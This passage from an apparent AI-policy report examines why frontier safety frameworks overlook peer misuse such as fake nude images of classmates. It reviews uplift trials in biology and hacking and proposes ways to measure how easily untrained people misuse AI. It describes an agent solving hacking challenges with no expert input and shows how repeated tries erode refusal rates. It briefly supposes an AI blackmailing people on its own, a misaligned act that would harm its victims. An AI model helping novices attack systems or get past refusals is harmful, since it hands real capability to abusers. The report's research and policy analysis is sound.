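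### Why peer misuse falls outside

OpenAI tracks a risk most closely if it meets five criteria. There must be a plausible path from the AI capability to the harm, testers must be able to measure the capability, and the harm must be severe. The harm must also be "net new," meaning that the same kind of person could not have done the same thing as cheaply without frontier AI, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

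Fake nude images of classmates would fit some of these criteria well. The harm is often immediate, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. The "net new" criterion is harder to apply. OpenAI gives 2021 as an example of a baseline, and few 15-year-olds could have made a convincing fake then. A 15-year-old can now make one with a nudify site, but the site may not use a frontier model, in which case frontier AI adds little. No single school case comes near OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. The criteria for plausibility and measurement also refer to severe harm, so whether these images qualify depends mostly on where that threshold is set.

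Adding cases together might change the result. About 5 percent of American teenagers know of an AI-made sexual image of themselves. If that rate holds in public high schools, roughly 765,000 students there know of one. Nobody has measured what share of them suffered a grave psychological injury, but an invented share of one in a hundred would give more than 7,000 students, which is "thousands of people." OpenAI does not specify whether separate cases can be added together or whether psychological injuries count, though most of its examples, such as terrorist attacks and the hacking of military systems, are large single events.

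SB 53 rules out this kind of addition by requiring a single incident. The 60 known victims in the Lancaster Country Day School case exceed the law's threshold of 50, but the case would not qualify even if a court accepted trauma and anxiety as serious injuries. The law also requires the model to have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. Extortion is one of the crimes the law lists. The law could therefore cover an AI system that blackmailed people on its own, if enough of them were badly hurt, but not an AI tool that a boy used to blackmail his classmates.

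OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention proportionate to their size. Google DeepMind (2025) similarly says its framework addresses risks in proportion to their severity. Companies can also learn from frequent harms as they occur. If people start using an image editor to make fake nude images of classmates, its maker can fix the product after the first complaints, but waiting for pandemics to happen is not a safe way to learn how to prevent them. OpenAI makes part of this argument itself. It treats past deployments as an important source of information on existing risks, but notes that new risks may require safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

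The argument works only if complaints reach someone who can act on them. Most victims appear to tell neither their school nor the police, and few would know which company's model produced the image. A developer can also learn of the misuse too late to help the people already depicted.

In April 2026 Google partly extended its framework to lesser harms by adding "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear in models below its main thresholds. So far these levels cover only Google's existing concerns of weapons of mass destruction, AI research and misalignment, not personal harms. Google says it may add levels for other risks as its threat modeling develops.

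### Where companies handle everyday misuse

All four companies present their frameworks as one part of a larger effort. For other harms, Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many risks below the severity threshold, and Google says its other practices cover risks outside the framework.

The large developers' usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a product, ban sexual content involving children and non-consensual intimate imagery of adults. The best-known form of peer misuse is therefore already against the rules. But the rules bind only the developer's own customers, so they don't cover the people who use or run nudify sites.

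Such policies are enforced largely by trust and safety teams, who write rules for online services, investigate abuse and decide which content to remove. According to Kelley and colleagues, the field has mostly reacted to harm after it occurred, for example by taking down posts that users had flagged, but is moving toward building protection into product design. Experts from these teams do think about unskilled attackers, and some of the harms they deal with, such as cyberbullying, never required skill.

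Platforms' main technical defense against CSAM works poorly against new fakes. Platforms compute a hash, or digital fingerprint, for each known abusive image and compare it with the hashes of users' uploads. The method can recognize an image even after small changes. It has been useful because a fairly limited stock of images, perhaps several hundred thousand, used to circulate repeatedly. But a fake that a boy made this morning has no hash on file, so until someone reports it, a platform has to rely on software that judges the content of unfamiliar images. Volume is also a problem. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children received more than 20 million reports of suspected abusive content in 2024, and Kelley and colleagues describe concern that AI could produce enough unique images to overwhelm the system.

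Developers do some testing for everyday misuse before release and report it in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and safeguards. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), by the AI company Reflection, has a section on child-safety policies and evaluations in its safety chapter, alongside tests on biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Across all categories of harm, Beam refused or redirected 88.9 percent of harmful requests on average and complied with 81.5 percent of harmless ones.

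An average like this can hide large differences between categories. A model might refuse nearly every sexual request about a child and still write a cruel rumor about a named classmate. Reflection built Beam for coding, reasoning and agentic tasks, so its results are weak evidence about photo-editing tools. Because Beam is open-weight, its users can also retrain it to refuse less.

Ten companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Stability AI, also made joint commitments in April 2024, when they adopted child-safety principles drawn up by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. They agreed to keep CSAM out of their training data, to evaluate models for child safety before release, and to keep addressing the risks afterward. The principles mention services that nudify images of children, so the industry has recognized this kind of peer misuse for more than two years. But the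 principles set no score that models must meet, and the companies that signed were mainstream developers and platforms, not operators of nudify sites. The principles also cover only people under 18, so adults such as teachers and university students have to rely on more general rules.

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, the main international review of AI risks, also covers the subject. The first of its four sections on malicious use is about AI-generated content and criminal activity. Bengio and colleagues give that section about five pages, which cover scams, fraud and blackmail as well as non-consensual intimate imagery. The sections on manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks are about seven pages each.

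### What can delay a release

The frameworks and the everyday rules differ most in what happens when a test goes badly.

| | Harms in the frameworks | Peer misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Can the model do something dangerous enough to reach a threshold? | Does it refuse harmful requests, including those in child-safety tests? |
| What can delay release | Reaching a threshold without adequate safeguards | The company's judgment, with no threshold in its framework |
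| What the company publishes | Thresholds in advance, then test results and an assessment of the risk | Rules for users, and whatever test results it chooses to report |

OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At a "Critical" threshold, the rules also apply during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further work until it has specified adequate safeguards.

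In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) had reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. Under its published thresholds, OpenAI would never have to spend that much on preventing peer misuse.

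Even so, a threshold binds a company less tightly than it may seem to. Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its models acceptable whatever other developers did. Its 2026 policy separates what the company plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry, because the company fears that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. Google can approve a release partly because similar models with few safeguards are already available, so one more would add little risk. This reasoning would justify releasing almost any image-editing product, because nudify sites already exist.

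A company can also delay a release even if no threshold requires it. Zhang notes that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of cybersecurity concerns, although its policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. In principle, a developer could do the same with an image model that failed its child-safety tests, but outsiders would have no published standard for judging whether it should have withheld the model.

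The frameworks also produce more public information. Anthropic's policy requires regular risk reports that explain how a model's abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards fit together. Anthropic may remove sensitive details and aims to have independent experts review the reports. None of the four frameworks requires a comparable report on how ordinary customers use a product to hurt people they know.

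A framework could cover peer misuse without a new capability test. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks in OpenAI's governance framework, but OpenAI has set no detailed tiers for it and considers monitoring after release a better response than testing beforehand. Monitoring could also be the better response to peer misuse, because a developer that runs its own service can watch for people who upload a classmate's photo and ask for something sexual. If so, the lack of a pre-release threshold matters less, provided that the developer does the monitoring and someone checks that it works.

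Monitoring is not possible for open-weight models, so anything the developer wants to do about misuse has to happen before release.

### A taxonomy of attackers without the peer

Zhang's taxonomy of threat actors, a master's project submitted to Tsinghua University in June 2026, is written mainly for developers of open-weight models. Zhang argues that a safety test is hard to interpret unless the testers say in advance which threat actors they have in mind. Two companies may both report that their models are safe against misuse by novices, but the results are not comparable if one company means biology graduates and the other means anybody with a laptop.

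Each of the taxonomy's six attributes has four or five tiers. Zhang's main example is a radicalized graduate researcher with some training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory, little money and several months to prepare. Since this person already has much of the relevant knowledge, Zhang suggests testing whether a model helps with planning, and recruiting participants with real expertise. Testing second-year undergraduates on factual questions would produce a misleading result.

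The lowest tiers fit a typical schoolboy with a nudify tool:

| Attribute | Lowest tier |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Uses AI through existing interfaces |
| Prior domain knowledge | Has none that is relevant |
| Organizational capacity | Acts alone or in a very small group |
| Operational infrastructure | Has only publicly available resources |
| Financial capacity | Can spend less than $1,000 |
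| Time horizon | Plans and acts within 24 hours |

Some people in these tiers are dangerous. Zhang's example of a minimal-budget attack is the 2010 stabbing of the British member of parliament Stephen Timms, which cost at most about $75.

The taxonomy can therefore describe the schoolboy's resources, but it does not identify him as a peer. It has no fixed list of actor types, and Zhang's only other worked example is a five-person criminal group that wants money. The paper covers only weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. It describes attackers only by their capacities, so a classmate and a stranger on another continent would get the same profile if they had the same phone and the same amount of free time, even though knowing the girl gives the classmate an advantage. One tier of the infrastructure attribute covers people with privileged access. This could perhaps include access to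 a private Instagram account, but Zhang's examples are things like laboratories and company computer systems.

This would be easy to fix, because Zhang designed the taxonomy so that others could add attributes. A seventh attribute could record the attacker's connection to the target, from stranger to classmate or colleague to member of the same household. It would fit Zhang's principle that each attribute should describe something that helps an attacker do harm, and it might also help researchers study cyberattacks by disgruntled employees.

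Persuading developers to use it would be harder. Zhang observes that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek, which most need to plan ahead, have published little about the attackers they expect. The most detailed descriptions mostly come from companies that keep their models on their own servers.

### The sense in which peer misuse is neglected

Frontier safety frameworks neglect peer misuse, although AI companies and researchers as a whole do not. The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta set no threshold for it, so even if a model makes peer misuse easy, they do not require the company to hold it back until safeguards improve. They also do not describe an ordinary person who wants to hurt someone they know. The neglect is greater when the victim is an adult or the faked material is not sexual, because the industry's child-safety commitments do not cover those cases.

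## What uplift studies measure and leave out

Researchers usually measure uplift by setting a task, randomly giving some participants AI and limiting the others to internet search. Such a trial can show whether AI helps people succeed at something harmful, but not whether it leads more people to try, which is probably the larger effect in peer misuse.

### Differences, ratios and odds

Researchers can express uplift as a difference or as a ratio:

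- difference = success rate with AI − success rate without AI
- ratio = success rate with AI ÷ success rate without AI

If 10 percent of people succeed without AI and 20 percent succeed with it, the uplift can be reported as a difference of 10 percentage points or a ratio of 2. A rise from 1 percent to 3 percent triples the success rate but adds only two successes per 100 attempts, while a rise from 50 percent to 80 percent adds 30, although the ratio is only 1.6. Anyone estimating harm needs either the difference or both the ratio and the starting rate.

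Some studies report an odds ratio instead. The odds of success are the successes divided by the failures, so a success rate of 20 percent means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of success rates when success is rare, but it can be far larger when success is common. For example, a rise from 20 percent to 95 percent multiplies the success rate by 4.75 but the odds by 76.

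Researchers do not agree on what "uplift" means. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that one paper from the research institute RAND applies the word to any improvement in human performance, while the British government's AI institute applies it to harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for one model version's improvement over another, with no human participants.

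The choice of comparison also affects the result. In the trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection tested whether its Beam model gave novices more help in planning a biological attack than a rival model, Kimi K3. That comparison is reasonable for a company deciding whether a release would add to existing risk, but it would show no difference between two models that were equally helpful to an attacker, however dangerous both were. Reflection concluded that neither model gave novices material help, though the trial had only 20 participants, one of whom had an extreme result.

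### Biology in the laboratory and on a screen

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Active Site randomly assigned 77 to use leading chatbots as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work on tasks that represent steps in making a virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and the chatbots ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

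Four people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five (6.6 percent) in the control group. The uplift was slightly negative, at −1.4 percentage points or a ratio of 0.79. With only nine successes, chance could easily have produced this gap. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19 percent would succeed without AI and 40 percent with it.

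The partial results looked better for AI. In the AI group, 69 percent of participants succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the low completion rates became clear, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned to report.

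*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organization SecureBio, found a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks. The study gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and programming problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those with only the internet, but this figure is an odds ratio. Average accuracy was about 5 percent with only the internet and just over 17 percent with AI, or about 3.4 times as high. Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also attempted.

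The study was only partly randomized. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between working with AI and without it, while 47 with scientific training and programming experience worked under one condition, usually on a single task. AI made no clear difference on one of the longest tasks, where people scored 53 percent with it and 58 percent without. The researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper for that task, and they suspect that this removed much of the advantage AI would have provided in finding it, since uplift depends on what the control group already has.

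The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a similar effect on written work. The odds of writing feasible instructions for a laboratory procedure were 4.7 times as high for non-experts using leading models as for a group using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). How much this raises the success rate depends on the internet group's rate. If 20 percent of that group had succeeded, 54 percent would have done so with AI, or 2.7 times as many. If 50 percent had succeeded, the rate with AI would have been 82 percent, only 1.6 times as high.

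UK AISI also says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for this link in the cell-growing task and did not find it. Even where the link exists, success may lead to heavier use, because someone whose experiment is going well has more reason to keep asking questions.

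### Hacking with a chatbot and with an agent

UK AISI commissioned RAND to run a comparable trial on hacking. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people, some novices and others with technical backgrounds, attempted three series of practice challenges, each series representing an attack from beginning to end. Half the participants had access to AI.

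Almost nobody completed the harder series, with or without AI. On the easiest series, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Among those who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. AI seems to help the least skilled most, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Refusals slowed some people down. Half of those with AI had at least one request refused, and 40 percent of those refused needed three or more further messages.

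The trial ended in January 2026, and within months its results no longer described what AI could do. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to an AI agent, a system that carries out a series of steps itself instead of only giving advice. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Its instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and the researchers intervened only to deal with stalled processes.

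Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install the agent can now carry out attacks that were beyond non-experts in 2025. This is an inference, because the researchers ran the agent themselves and recruited no novices. The inference is fairly strong, since they used no expertise that a novice would lack, though some people may still find the installation daunting. Nobody defended the practice targets, so real attacks could be harder.

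### Why the results differ

The table compares the four studies that differ most clearly.

| Study | AI | Who did the work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Chatbots, mid-2025 | Novices, by hand in a laboratory | 5.2% succeeded with AI, 6.6% without |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chatbots, mostly from 2025 | Novices, on a screen | Over 17% accuracy with AI, about 5% without |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Chatbots, 2025 | Novices and technical users, on a screen | Up 18 points for novices on the easiest series; almost no completions on the harder ones |
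| Sperisen and colleagues | Agent, April 2026 | The agent, under light supervision | All challenges solved |

The two biology studies probably disagree because they tested different kinds of work. Participants in both used much the same generation of chatbots, so the age of the models does not explain the difference. A chatbot can answer a written question almost completely, but a person in a laboratory still has to handle the equipment and notice when something goes wrong. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

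Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, similarly conclude from a wider review that AI mainly helps with digital tasks and that practical skill remains a substantial barrier to physical ones. They also cite a later analysis arguing that other researchers exaggerate this barrier. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates across studies, because the studies range from written tests to laboratory work.

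Novices also get less from a chatbot than they could. In the Scale AI study, models working alone often scored higher than the people using them. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although a picture of a failed experiment might have helped the chatbot diagnose it. METR (2026), one of whose staff helped run that trial, therefore warns that trials may underestimate what a model could do for people who have had more time to learn to use it.

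An agent largely removes this problem, since its user does not have to understand the advice or carry it out. The two RAND studies do not show how much of the improvement came from the model acting as an agent, because the later study also used newer models and replaced the participants with researchers. But the change resembles the one in photo editing, where hosted nudify services took over the skilled work.

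Trials also go out of date quickly. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million and says it took a team of four more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. METR suggests repeating such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. This would be cheaper than it sounds, because adding another model to an existing trial costs little. It is also hard to keep a control group from using AI. Active Site blocked chatbots on the control group's devices, but four of the 76 members still reported using AI occasionally.

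### Whether people would have tried

In all the trials with human participants, the researchers chose the task. Active Site paid people by the hour and added a bonus for completing the study. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon trial in which researchers asked 527 participants to plan an attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also gave each participant a target and a page about an invented attacker's life, radicalization and motives. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones AI had helped to produce. The improvement with AI met Amazon's standard for material uplift only for radiological weapons, and the company added safeguards before releasing the model.

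Assigning the motive makes sense in a study of weapons. People who want to cause mass casualties are rare, so a researcher who waited for volunteers to form that intention would learn nothing about the model. But assigning it fixes participation at 100 percent, because everyone in the trial tries, with or without AI. Gupta and colleagues also excluded people with no relevant scientific training from all but the nuclear scenarios, reasoning that they could not act on a model's guidance. For fake nude images, however, people without any training are the main group of interest.

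An invented example shows how much this can matter. In a school of 1,000 pupils, five try to make a fake nude image of a classmate with old photo-editing tools, and one succeeds. After an easy app appears, 40 try and 38 succeed. Each success harms one victim.

| | Old tools | App | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils who try | 5 | 40 | 8 times |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 20% | 95% | 4.75 times |
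| Victims | 1 | 38 | 38 times |

A trial that told one group of pupils to use the old tools and another to use the app would find the 4.75-fold increase in success. It would miss the eightfold increase in attempts, and so most of the 38-fold increase in victims. Splitting the number who try into people and participation turns the earlier formula for expected harm into:

harm = people × participation × success rate × harm per case

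If the harm to each victim is one unit, the old tools cause 1,000 × 0.005 × 0.20 × 1 = 1 unit of harm and the app causes 1,000 × 0.04 × 0.95 × 1 = 38 units. If the five original pupils are among the 40, the other 35, who would not have tried without the app, account for about 33 of the 37 additional victims (35 × 0.95).

The numbers are made up, though the 4 percent participation rate is within the 1 to 5 percent range estimated from the American surveys. The increase in participation is much less certain, because nobody measured how many teenagers tried to make such images before the apps existed. If only ten pupils tried with the app, rather than 40, participation would only double, and the higher success rate would have the larger effect.

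Analysts of cyberattacks already use a similar formula. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance of success and the damage from each success. It distinguishes "efficacy uplift," an increase in the chance of success, from "volume uplift," an increase in the number of attacks people can launch. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out the same approach for AI risks generally. Both estimate AI's effect by asking experts how evidence such as test scores would change each factor, so their figures for volume are informed opinions rather than observations.

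Counting attempts per person would be useful for peer misuse too, because harm can be great even when few pupils take part. In the Lancaster Country Day School case, two boys made about 350 images of some 60 victims. An app that takes seconds to use makes it easier both to start making such images and to continue.

The choice of comparison also matters when an easy tool already exists. If 95 percent of attempts succeed on a nudify website, and a social network then adds an assistant that works equally well, a trial comparing the two would find no uplift. But if the assistant is already on every pupil's phone, twice as many pupils might try to make nude images, which would double the number of victims. The developer could truthfully report no uplift even though its product caused half of the harm.

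Some trials do provide limited evidence about motivation. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI helped novices most with the first questions in each series, an effect they call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue. In the Active Site trial, people with AI were also more likely to begin the tasks available to them. These findings suggest that AI can affect whether people start a difficult step and persist with it. But the participants had all agreed to take part in a study, which is very different from deciding to hurt a classmate.

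Success in a trial is also a poor guide to total harm when other obstacles remain. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to imagine a repeat of the Active Site trial in which 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it. Their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3 percent to 0.7 percent. A fivefold uplift roughly doubled the estimated risk, partly because an outbreak depends on more than laboratory skill and partly because the estimate included accidents. In the school example, by contrast, harm grows by more than the uplift because the app also draws in new people.

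### Why peer misuse lacks trials of its own

None of these trials concerns image abuse, harassment or stalking, and uplift research has concentrated on other subjects. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies, but they limited the list to weapons of mass destruction, so trials on peer misuse could exist without appearing there. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites interviews with 16 people who had run uplift trials in fields including biosecurity, cybersecurity, education and labor.

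Trials on peer misuse face different obstacles from those in weapons research. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, points out that researchers cannot recruit terrorists and must decide which of a terrorist's characteristics their volunteers should share. Ordinary teenagers are much easier to find for a study of peer misuse, but the task itself is harder to make safe. A weapons study can stop at a written plan or use a safer laboratory task, whereas making a fake nude image already does most of the harm, so researchers cannot stop participants earlier and still learn whether they would have succeeded.

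Researchers who asked pupils to make an AI sexual image of a pupil could also be soliciting a crime, because the image may count as CSAM. An ethics board would be very unlikely to approve such a study, even if the researchers promised to delete everything afterward. Using photographs of consenting adults would avoid the worst of these problems, but the act would no longer be misuse. The trial would then show only whether the tool works, which researchers can find out by testing it themselves.

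Written harassment would be easier to study. Participants could write a damaging complaint about an invented colleague, some with a chatbot and some without, and independent readers could judge how convincing each complaint was. Such a trial would not show how many employees would send a false complaint about a real person. For stalking, adult volunteers might agree to let participants look for information about them, but a volunteer who expects the search cannot stand in for a frightened former partner.

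Researchers therefore need other methods. Surveys such as Thorn's can estimate how many people take part, but not how many of the makers would have acted without an easy tool. Repeating a survey as tools spread would help, though changes in publicity, school rules and the law over the same period could also affect the results.

A vignette study is one way to isolate the effect of ease. Researchers describe an imaginary situation and ask people what they, or someone their age, would do. They could tell half the respondents that making a fake image takes an afternoon and the other half that it takes a minute, then compare the answers. No one would have to make an image. But people predict their own behavior badly or may not admit what they would do. In Thorn's survey, for instance, non-victims expected to tell adults far more often than victims actually had.

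Harmless stand-in tasks show what people can do. Greenstadt and Dolan-Gavitt (2023), in *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?*, asked people to make a fake video of a person saying a set sentence. In the first study, 39 participants could use any tool they liked within a time limit, and 23.1 percent produced a complete fake with sound and pictures. In the second, the researchers specified the tools, and 58.6 percent of 29 participants fit the speech to the video. The studies used separate groups, so the gap only roughly measures how much being given a suitable tool helps. The participants also had advanced computer skills, and the fakes were not realistic enough to fool examiners completely. The success rate would probably be much higher with current tools.

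Greenstadt and Dolan-Gavitt assigned the task, so their figures don't measure who would have chosen to do it. Researchers could study that choice with a voluntary, harmless stand-in. For example, they might give some students a slow photo editor and others a one-click app, then count how many in each group put a silly hat on a photo of a friend who has agreed to it. To apply the result to fake nude images, they would have to assume that convenience increases cruelty about as much as it increases harmless joking.

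## How evaluations could measure ease of misuse

Ease of misuse is how little time, money, knowledge and risk it takes for an ordinary person to get a harmful result. AI safety tests rarely involve observing ordinary people as they use AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song et al., 2026) notes that current evaluations emphasize fixed sets of test questions, outside annotators and experts who attack the model. It calls for studies of human users instead.

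Usability tests, which product designers already use, could measure ease of misuse. In these tests, people try typical tasks with a product while observers record how long they take, how many finish and what mistakes they make, according to the review *Usability testing* (2010). A safety team could take the same measurements with a harmful task, or a harmless imitation of one. Unlike a designer, who wants people to finish quickly, the team would hope they give up.

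### Seven parts of ease

Someone who wants to hurt a classmate with AI has to find a tool, pay for it, work out how to use it, supply a photo or recording, get past any refusals and show the result to other people, if possible without getting caught. Evaluations can measure each of these steps in its own natural unit.

| Part | Unit |
|---|---|
| Time to find a tool | Minutes from the first search to a tool that works |
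| Money | Dollars spent up to the first usable result |
| Knowledge | Hints needed, from a list the researchers prepared |
| Number of attempts | Requests made, up to and including the first success |
| Source material | Photos of the target, or seconds of recorded speech |
| Chance of being identified | Percentage of misusers whom the company, school or police can name within 30 days |
| Steps to reach an audience | Taps or clicks between the finished result and the first viewer |

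Some of these factors are easy to count. One is the amount of source material needed, which fell from about 20 photos with add-ons to one with later sites. Another is the number of steps to reach an audience, which is zero when an assistant replies in public.

Knowledge is harder to measure because researchers can't observe it directly. When a tester gets stuck, they can offer the next hint on a list and count the hints used. A product that most people can operate without hints requires almost no knowledge.

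A user's true chance of being identified may differ from what the user believes it to be. Even if a company can trace every account, that will not deter a boy who thinks he is anonymous. Testers can estimate their chance of being identified as a percentage, and the company can compare their estimates with the true figure to judge whether a clear warning might help.

It would be a mistake to add the seven parts into one score. That would require an exchange rate between minutes, dollars and photos, and the right rate differs from person to person. Ten dollars is a small sum to most adults, but a 14-year-old without a bank card may have no way to spend it online. A more meaningful summary is the share of untrained people who get all the way to the end:

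share who finish = share who find a tool × share of those who can pay × share of those who get a usable result

If the three shares are 90, 80 and 95 percent, 68 percent finish. If app stores made the tool harder to find and only 45 percent found it, 34 percent would finish, without any change to the AI. Halving any one of the shares halves the total, so every stage is worth measuring, including those the model's developer does not control.

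### What existing methods show about an untrained person

A refusal benchmark is a fixed list of harmful requests used to test how many a model refuses. *The Science of Evaluating Foundation Models* (2025) mentions one list of 220,000 prompts and another that tests AI agents on 110 harmful behaviors. Such lists are cheap to run and make it easy to compare models. But each request is sent only once, in the list's wording, so a benchmark estimates the result of a person's first try. It does not measure what happens on a second try or how the person found the product.

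*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot benchmark that comes closer to the ordinary user than most. It was developed by MLCommons, a nonprofit whose board includes academics and technology companies. The official version has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 kinds of hazard, and gives each chatbot one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. It was designed with two types of user in mind, neither of them an expert. The "naive" user asks for harmful material straightforwardly, while the "knowledgeable" user has a basic understanding of AI safety measures. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), which presents an earlier version, is more explicit and describes an adult who is willing to inflict harm but has little idea of how AI models or their safeguards work. Apart from age, this description would fit many of the schoolboys in news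 reports.

Several of AILuminate's categories also cover things that peers do to each other, such as sexual harassment, sharing intimate images without consent, threats and defamation. But version 1.0 uses only text, and each test consists of one prompt and one reply, so it cannot assess photo editors or how a system responds when a user keeps asking. The grading rules also suit public lies better than private ones. A reply counts as defamation only if it is verifiably false, and graders cannot check whether a rumor about an unknown 15-year-old is true. Ghosh and colleagues write that the benchmark's categories describe hazardous content and that they did not develop them to assess the risk of actual harm.

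Expert red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker, mostly tests whether someone could use a system for a given harm at all. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) treats this as the first stage in studying misuse, followed by how well the system serves that purpose and whether people use it that way in practice. A specialist succeeds with one harmful result, however much skill it took, so a success does not show that a tenth-grader could do the same.

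A failed attack by experts is more informative, since untrained people are unlikely to manage what specialists could not. It is not conclusive, though, and Goldstein and Sastry warn that a company with a small red team may feel falsely assured about misuse that the public later discovers. The second stage of their framework is closer to ease of misuse, because it includes cost and a comparison with other methods. However, the framework covers only general-purpose systems and leaves out tools designed for one narrow harm, such as nudify sites, whose harmful capability is obvious without a red team.

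"Abusability" testing starts from the product rather than the model. *What is Abusability Testing and Why is it Necessary?* (nchi, 2020) describes it as a standardized approach to the ways people can use a technology platform to harm others, intentionally or not, though in practice there seems to be no agreed standard. One version is the safety review that Freed and colleagues proposed, in which an engineer tries to hurt someone with each new feature.

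*A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) shows what such a review can find. In workshops, participants discussed a phone keyboard that would tell users how toxic a message was before they sent it. The feature was meant to make people reconsider their messages, but participants saw that a bully could treat the score as a game, or as confirmation that an insult would hurt. They also thought the potential for abuse varied by type of user. This type of review can reveal harms that no list of forbidden requests would include. But it produces a description rather than a number, and it still relies on people imagining what an untrained person would do.

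A framework by Weidinger and colleagues helps classify these methods. Li and colleagues explain that it divides the system around generative AI into three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For ease of misuse, the layers cover different parts of the list.

| Layer | What a researcher would study | Parts of ease |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model and its filter, without a user | Source material; refusal of single requests |
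| Human interaction | A person using the product | Time, money, knowledge, attempts and steps to an audience |
| Systemic impact | A school or a whole population | The true chance of being identified; how many people take part |

Refusal benchmarks and red-teaming test capability, meaning what an untrained person might be able to get. Only studies of human interaction can show what untrained people actually obtain. Most of the seven parts belong to this human-interaction layer, between capability and systemic impact. Evidence about image abuse is thinnest here because researchers cannot ask volunteers to commit it. Surveys, school records and police data can provide evidence of systemic impact, but usually only after a product is on sale.

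### What happens when people try again

A refusal rate can sound more reassuring than it is, because someone whose request fails can simply make another. Suppose a product refuses each request with probability *r*, and suppose that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the next. The chance of at least one success in *n* tries is then:

chance of success = 1 − rⁿ

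| Refusal rate | 1 try | 3 tries | 20 tries | Tries needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 14% | 64% | 14 |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 18% | 69 |

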